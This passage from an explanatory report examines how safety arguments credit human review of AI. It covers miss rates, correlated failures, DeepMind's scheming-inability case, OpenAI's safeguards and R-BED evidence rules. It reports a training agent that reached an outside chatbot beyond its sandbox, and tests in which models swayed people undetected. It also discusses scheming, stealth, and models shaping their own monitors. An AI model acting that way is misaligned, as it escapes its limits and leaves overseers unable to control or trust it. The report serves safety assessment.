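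Confidence falls partly because of the method. The worst prior assumes that a good reviewer misses exactly 2% of errors, whereas most assessors would allow that she might be much better. A clean record no longer lowers confidence if the assessor thinks a system may be completely free of faults, but it is hard to believe that a person never misses an error. A few misses can also help, because they rule out all-or-nothing tests. A reviewer who misses two errors and then catches several hundred can eventually earn more confidence than one who misses none. It would probably be quicker to show that the tests are hard enough, for instance by including errors that other reviewers often miss.

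An analyst also can't use one conservative prior for every claim. Salako and Muhammad (2025) point out in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that the most conservative prior depends on the claim. A prior that is pessimistic about a reviewer's miss rate may not be the most pessimistic about whether she will catch the next 50 errors.

### Chains of AI components

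Many AI systems pass work from one model to another before a person sees it. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) reports on 18,000 tasks in which one AI agent handed its work to another, with the results scored by fixed rules. When both agents used the same model, both failed on 90% of the tasks on which either failed. Using a different model for the second agent reduced this overlap, but choosing one from a different company made no further difference.

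Whether such overlap makes multiplication unsafe depends on how the parts fit together. Suppose two agents each fail on 10% of tasks:

| | If independent | With complete overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 81% | 90% |
| Both fail | 1% | 10% |

If two agents each succeed 90% of the time and a job needs both to succeed, multiplying their success rates gives 81%. The true figure is higher if they tend to fail on the same tasks, but it could be as low as 80% if they tend to fail on different ones. In human review, the second agent is there to catch the first one's failures, so the relevant figure is how often both fail. Multiplying their failure rates gives 1%, which is too low if they tend to fail on the same tasks.

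Without the independence assumption, the reliability that can be guaranteed may be very low. For four steps that each succeed 75% of the time, independence predicts that all four succeed on 32% of tasks, but the guaranteed minimum is zero. Bhardwaj and colleagues raise that minimum by measuring how often groups of steps succeed together. Their method treats the probability of each possible pattern of successes and failures as an unknown, then finds the values that give the lowest reliability while fitting the measurements within their margins of error. On data from a four-step chain, the guaranteed reliability was 25% using measurements of single steps and pairs, and 41% when groups of three were added. The number of patterns grows from 16 for four steps to over a million for 20, and *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence* (2020) notes that such calculations quickly become intractable.

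With one AI and one reviewer, there is only one pair to measure, so the method adds nothing to a direct count of the reviewer's misses. It becomes useful with a third layer, such as an automated checker. If the team has tested the checker and the reviewer only separately, under the Fréchet bound it can claim no more risk reduction than the better of the two achieves alone. To claim more, the team has to test both on the same errors.

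#### Why a fitted model can mislead

Engineers often fit a standard model of dependence to their data and report its prediction with a margin of error. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that this approach can get worse as data accumulate. In their example, each of three components succeeds 60% of the time, and each pair succeeds together 46.5% of the time. A common model fits those figures exactly and predicts that all three fail together 20.4% of the time. Another pattern of dependence fits them equally well, but under it all three fail together 26.5% of the time.

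If the second pattern is the true one, more data on single components and pairs will narrow the margin of error around 20.4% until it excludes the true value, and the analyst won't be able to detect the error from those data. A team runs the same risk if it fits Han's smooth range of difficulty to pairs of checks and uses it to predict how ten will perform. Bhardwaj and colleagues still report the fitted model's estimate, but only as a diagnostic. A large gap between that estimate and the guaranteed figure suggests that measuring larger groups would be worthwhile.

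Their own guarantee assumes that tasks are independent trials, which Salako and Zhao question. Treating the sample as smaller than it was, to allow for clustering, changed their guaranteed reliability by less than three percentage points. The guarantee applies only to the models and mix of tasks in the test.

### Are worst-case bounds too loose to use?

Under the Fréchet bound, a careful pharmacist gets the same zero credit as somebody who approves everything unread. The bound is therefore useless for choosing between them, and a company that took it literally might stop paying for review that prevents harm. Even a rough best estimate is better for decisions like these.

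A safety argument, by contrast, has to show that the risk is below some limit, so a loose bound is good enough if it meets that limit. If a company needs review to halve the risk, the split by kind of hazard in the earlier example already guarantees more than that, and nobody has to find 61 AI errors. If it needs a factor of 10, the split isn't enough, and the company has to measure the miss rate directly or improve the AI.

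Between the two extremes, an assessor can apply Littlewood and Povyakalo's formula to any claim about dependence that they are prepared to defend. An assessor would struggle to defend putting only a 10% chance on human and AI failures being worse than independent, given how often studies have found that the two fail together. Raising that chance to 50% lowers the factor from 5.3 to 1.8. An assessor might more plausibly be 90% sure that the coincident-failure ratio is at most 3. Assigning the other 10% to complete overlap, as before, gives a joint failure probability of 0.37% and a factor of 2.7.

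A reviewer who finds nine hazards in ten may still miss every hazard the AI misses. In the rare-disease study, the senior doctors failed on all four of the cases that Claude got wrong. If there is a 10% chance that a reviewer misses everything the AI misses, her review can't be credited with reducing risk by more than a factor of 10. Claiming a factor of 100 requires at least 99% confidence that she doesn't.

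## How do safety arguments for AI credit human oversight in practice?

In 2025, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an argument that the company's model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. The argument relies on human oversight but includes no miss rate for it. Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months on the argument and wrote *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*.

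### DeepMind's comparison with employees

DeepMind reasons that a model would need two abilities to do severe harm covertly. One is situational awareness, which includes knowing and being able to use facts about itself and its deployment. The other is stealth as good as that of the most skilled humans. The company then reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro performed too poorly on tests to have either ability.

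The argument requires such a high level of stealth because of human oversight. DeepMind assumes that a company's ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from causing severe harm. If the company oversees an AI just as closely, the AI would need the same skill to cause such harm. This gives oversight almost full credit, because it implies that people miss close to 0% of severely harmful acts by any AI that is less stealthy than the best humans.

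*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* begins with the argument's strengths. The argument is about what a model can't do, which avoids the harder problem of proving that the model has the right goals. The reviewers find the structure clear and the tests thoughtful, and they commend DeepMind for releasing the tests. They also find the argument unusually transparent about its reliance on those tests and about some of the objections to it. Several of those objections concern human oversight. An AI may act faster than its overseers can and may write more code than they can properly review, and a company saves money by monitoring the AI less closely than its staff.

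The oversight premise has much less support. DeepMind's diagram labels that support "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph asserting that oversight of employees has worked in the past, which they call an intuitive analogy. The analogy depends on three claims that the paper does not establish: that ordinary oversight has prevented severe harm by insiders, that companies watch AI at least as closely as they watch people, and that the two are similar enough to compare.

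The reviewers cite two accidents against the claim about the past. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million, which is below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm. Nobody was hiding anything in either case, but the accidents are also relevant to deliberate harm, because a malicious change that looks like an honest mistake needs little stealth. A miss rate can't be calculated from them, since nobody knows how many equally dangerous changes human reviewers have stopped.

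The reviewers also built a counter-case, an organised argument that DeepMind's reliance on oversight is unjustified. DeepMind doesn't specify who reviews the model's work, who can block it or how quickly they must step in. Copies of one model can all make the same mistake at once, which employees are less likely to do. Models may also help write the monitoring software that later oversees them or their successors, in which case the oversight is not independent of the AI.

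One of DeepMind's own tests comes closer to measuring a miss rate. According to the reviewers, models in that test swayed people's decisions without detection 35% to 56% of the time. If people missed the same share of harmful acts at work, oversight would reduce risk by a factor of only 1.8 to 2.9. The reviewers think the test measures persuasion more than stealth, so these figures are not an estimate for Gemini 2.5 Pro in use. They are still far above the near-zero miss rate that the premise requires.

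The reviewers suggest repairing the argument with evidence of how well people and monitors perform in realistic adversarial conditions, and evidence that the layers of oversight are independent. This amounts to measuring the conditional miss probability and the dependence. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the argument to decide on a release or meant it as research, where a missing number would matter less. They say the gaps are typical of the field. The closest work they know of is by METR, a non-profit evaluator that has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports.

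### People in OpenAI's safeguards

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, describes safety cases as an "aspirational north star". The company acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

OpenAI's guidelines for training frontier AI safely give people at least two roles, according to IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a Chinese news report. Several senior managers should review the safety case for a training run, and each should be able to veto the run. Training should also pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.

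Neither role supports a particular amount of credit. The three managers with vetoes all read the same safety case, so an omission from it could mislead all of them, and they may not amount to three separate layers of protection. The automatic pause protects against a person being asleep or overwhelmed, but not against a person acknowledging the alert and wrongly deciding that it is harmless.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the company's wider approach, which covers models from training to public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, lists four kinds of safeguard: alignment, isolation, blocking of dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring. People work within several of these safeguards, but human review is not listed as a separate one. When employees use the coding tool Codex, for example,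 an automated check sends risky-looking actions back to them. After a release, people and AI agents look for misuse together. During training, many of the model's actions go ahead without a person reviewing each one.

The report's figures for human performance are response times. On 20 September 2026, an agent in training found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot. A monitor detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later. The job stopped after two and a half hours.

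This person had an easier task than someone who reads AI-written reports, because the monitor showed where to look. The arrangement is similar to a plant operator responding to an alarm, which process safety engineers credit only if the operator can finish in time. Three minutes is a quick start, but whether two and a half hours is soon enough depends on how fast the agent could have done damage. The miss rate for this kind of safety layer must also include every incident the monitor fails to detect, and we can't tell much about how many there are from a single success.

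### Rules for claiming credit

Srivastava's *R-BED* (Risk-Based Evaluability Design, 2026) proposes stricter rules for crediting safeguards, including human review. It covers the "configured system", meaning the model together with its instructions, tools, data, safeguards and setting. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York also take a whole-system approach in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), which Feakins and colleagues cite.

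Srivastava splits the expected loss from AI failures into three factors:

expected loss = P(AI failure) × P(harm given failure) × average severity of the harm

Human review mainly lowers the middle factor. Srivastava allows credit for it only after a team has tested reviewers with seeded errors at a realistic workload. The team must measure what share of the errors reviewers detect, how far they defer to the AI, how often they intervene wrongly and how fast they escalate problems. If reviewers can't block or reverse the AI's actions, the claim that they provide oversight fails outright.

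Srivastava also ranks safeguards by how much evidence supports them. The right-hand column applies the four levels to human review:

| Level | Requirement | Possible evidence for human review |
|---|---|---|
| **0: Present** | The safeguard exists on record | A policy that a person approves every report |
| **1: Designed** | Somebody has reviewed the design, and the model can't get round it | Software that holds each report until a person approves it |
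| **2: Observed** | Its measured performance meets a threshold set in advance, even on a cautious estimate | An upper bound on the miss rate that is below the threshold |
| **3: Verified** | An independent party has verified the measurements | An outside team's check of the seeded-error test |

If the possible harm is severe or irreversible, a safeguard gets credit only at level 2 or above, and Srivastava expects level 3. In such cases, a team that tests its own reviewers gets no credit. The mandatory double checks at the Sydney children's hospital would probably have stayed at level 1, because they had no detectable effect on errors.

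A cautious estimate of risk reduction can be far below the raw one. In one of Srivastava's invented examples, 12 of 40 failures cause harm without a safeguard and 1 of 80 does with it. The raw rates are 30% and 1.25%, which suggests a risk reduction factor of 24. Srivastava instead divides the upper confidence limit of the rate with the safeguard by the lower confidence limit of the rate without it, which gives 0.41, or a risk reduction factor of 2.4.

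Srivastava states that nobody has yet tested whether R-BED leads to better decisions. Tests with seeded errors are expensive, people can game them, and a record that satisfies every rule can still describe an unsafe system. Under the rules, teams must still work out for themselves how much harder the AI's own errors are to spot than the seeded ones.

### Finding the person behind several branches

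Even a well-supported miss rate can depend on one person's work. A safety argument is usually a tree, with the main claim at the top and evidence at the ends of the branches. Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna (2025), in *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument*, point out that a tree doesn't show when one factor weakens several branches. They had seen this happen when someone discovered, after the safety case was finished, that a piece of test equipment had been out of calibration, which cast doubt on every test that used it.

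In their method, each piece of evidence gets two numbers: x, the confidence that the evidence is sound, and v, how strongly it would support the claim if it were. When either of two pieces could support the claim alone, and nothing else does,

confidence in the claim = 1 − (1 − x₁v₁) × (1 − x₂v₂)

In one example, engineers are 90% sure of test results that offer 17% support, and 50% sure of a mathematical proof that would offer full support. The formula gives a combined confidence of 58%. It multiplies the doubts about the two pieces of evidence, which is valid only if those doubts are independent. They would not be independent if the same careless person had approved both the test results and the proof.

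Hobbs and colleagues therefore tag each piece of evidence with the people who produced and approved it, the equipment they used, and when it was submitted and approved. When a program finds a suspicious pattern, it lowers its confidence in all the evidence that shares the person, equipment or time involved, then recalculates the confidence in the main claim.

Hobbs and colleagues tried this on an argument about a train control system, with 58 claims and 42 pieces of evidence. The program flagged a 29-page report that an approver named Jane Green had approved in under three hours. She had also approved almost all the other verification reports, and casting doubt on her approvals cut confidence in the main claim by 67.68%. Hobbs and colleagues treat their confidence levels as rough starting points, so the decimals mean little, but a drop of about two-thirds is a good reason to have someone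 else check her work.

The same tags would be useful for human review of AI. If one model writes the reports, the automated tests and the errors that a team plants to test its reviewers, a tag for that model would link all three and expose the kind of circularity that worried DeepMind's reviewers. The method can't find a shared factor that nobody tagged, and the list of possible tags is practically endless. Hobbs and colleagues found adding tags by hand tedious, but review software could record names and times automatically.

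### From 80 seeded errors to a credited figure

Suppose an AI writes 10,000 reports a year and makes a serious error in 100 of them (1%). To test its reviewers, the company plants 80 varied errors in their ordinary work. The reviewers miss 12 (15%).

If the AI's errors were no harder to spot than the seeded ones, and the miss rate were exactly 15%, 15 errors would escape each year. Review would then reduce risk by a factor of 6.7, which is the figure that assumes human and AI failures are independent.

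With only 80 seeded errors, however, the true miss rate could be higher. If each seeded error counts as a separate trial, the 95% upper bound for 12 misses in 80 is 23.2%.

The company then needs to allow for the AI's own errors being harder to spot. It might assume that reviewers miss them twice as often as seeded errors, a coincident-failure ratio of 2. Shi and colleagues' results offer some support for this, because raters who had seen Sonnet's answers were about twice as likely to be wrong on questions Sonnet got wrong as on questions in general. The raters' task was quite different, so the safety argument should present the doubling as a judgement and explain the reason for it.

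conditional miss probability = 2 × 23.2% = 46.3%

errors that escape = 100 × 46.3% = 46 a year

| Assumption | AI errors missed | Errors that escape a year | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed rate, independence | 15% | 15 | 6.7 |
| Observed rate, doubled | 30% | 30 | 3.3 |
| Upper bound, independence | 23.2% | 23 | 4.3 |
| Upper bound, doubled | 46.3% | 46 | 2.2 |

The company can credit review with a factor of 2.2, about a third of the independence figure. If its target is at most 20 escaped errors a year, review meets the target under the independence figure but not under the credited one. For other purposes, such as deciding how many reviewers to hire, 30 escaped errors is a better estimate than 46, which includes a margin for the small sample.

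The result depends heavily on the allowance. If reviewers miss the AI's errors 1.5 times as often as seeded ones, 35 of the 100 errors escape. If the ratio is three, 70 escape. At a ratio of 4.3 or more, all 100 escape under this calculation, so review gets no credit.

Planting more errors would help less than learning how hard the AI's own errors are to spot. If the company planted 800 errors and reviewers still missed 15% (120), the upper bound on the miss rate would fall to 17.2%, and with the doubling, 34 errors would escape. If the company instead kept its 80 seeded errors and showed that the AI's errors were no harder to spot than those, the number of escaped errors would fall to 23. The company would therefore do better to collect confirmed AI errors and test reviewers on them than to write another 720 artificial ones.

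The AI's error rate of 1% is also an estimate. If the true rate is 2%, twice as many errors escape, but the factor of 2.2 stays the same as long as the errors are equally hard to spot. Complaints and later corrections provide a partial check. If the company learns of more than 60 escaped errors in a year, then probably either the AI errs more often than the company assumed or reviewers miss more than 46% of errors, since chance alone would produce that many in only about 2% of years. A low count would be much less informative, because the company may never learn of many escaped errors.

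### When the figure expires

DeepMind intended its argument to cover Gemini 2.5 Pro's immediate successors for four months. The external reviewers object that this limit isn't tied to anything measurable. Srivastava proposes giving each piece of evidence an expiry date and a list of its dependencies. By default, a major change to a critical dependency invalidates the evidence, and a minor change to one requires a new test.

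If the company switched to a new model, it would have to replace both the 1% error rate and the doubling, because a new model changes how often the AI errs and may also change how hard the errors are to spot. Suppose the new model errs in only 0.5% of reports, but reviewers miss 80% of those errors. Then 40 errors would escape each year, but the company would predict only 23 if it kept using the old miss rate.

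A heavier workload can invalidate the figure even if the model stays the same. At ten minutes each, 10,000 reports take about 1,670 hours to review, or roughly a year of full-time work for one reviewer. If the AI starts writing 20,000 reports and nobody hires another reviewer, each report gets five minutes. The reviewer would miss 93 errors if the miss rate stayed the same, and 140 if the rush raised it to 70%. Srivastava doesn't include workload among the example components, so the company should set its own limit on reports per reviewer and repeat the test when the workload exceeds that limit.

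A change to the interface can be easier to overlook. If the software starts to show the AI's summary above each report, or moves the source documents to another screen, reviewers may stop opening the sources. The results from the 80 seeded errors would then describe how reviewers worked before the change. The same problem arises if the company replaces experienced reviewers with new ones, or moves the AI to a different kind of report.

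Srivastava's rules for changes do not model how many small changes can add up to a large one. An expiry date on the authorisation limits this problem. For the risks that need the closest monitoring, Srivastava suggests renewal at least every 90 days, though only as an illustrative default. A company that keeps planting errors between renewals could notice when a heavier workload or a new interface makes reviewers miss more of them. After a change of model, it would also have to test reviewers on the new model's own errors, because their results on the planted errors might stay the same even if they miss more of the new model's.
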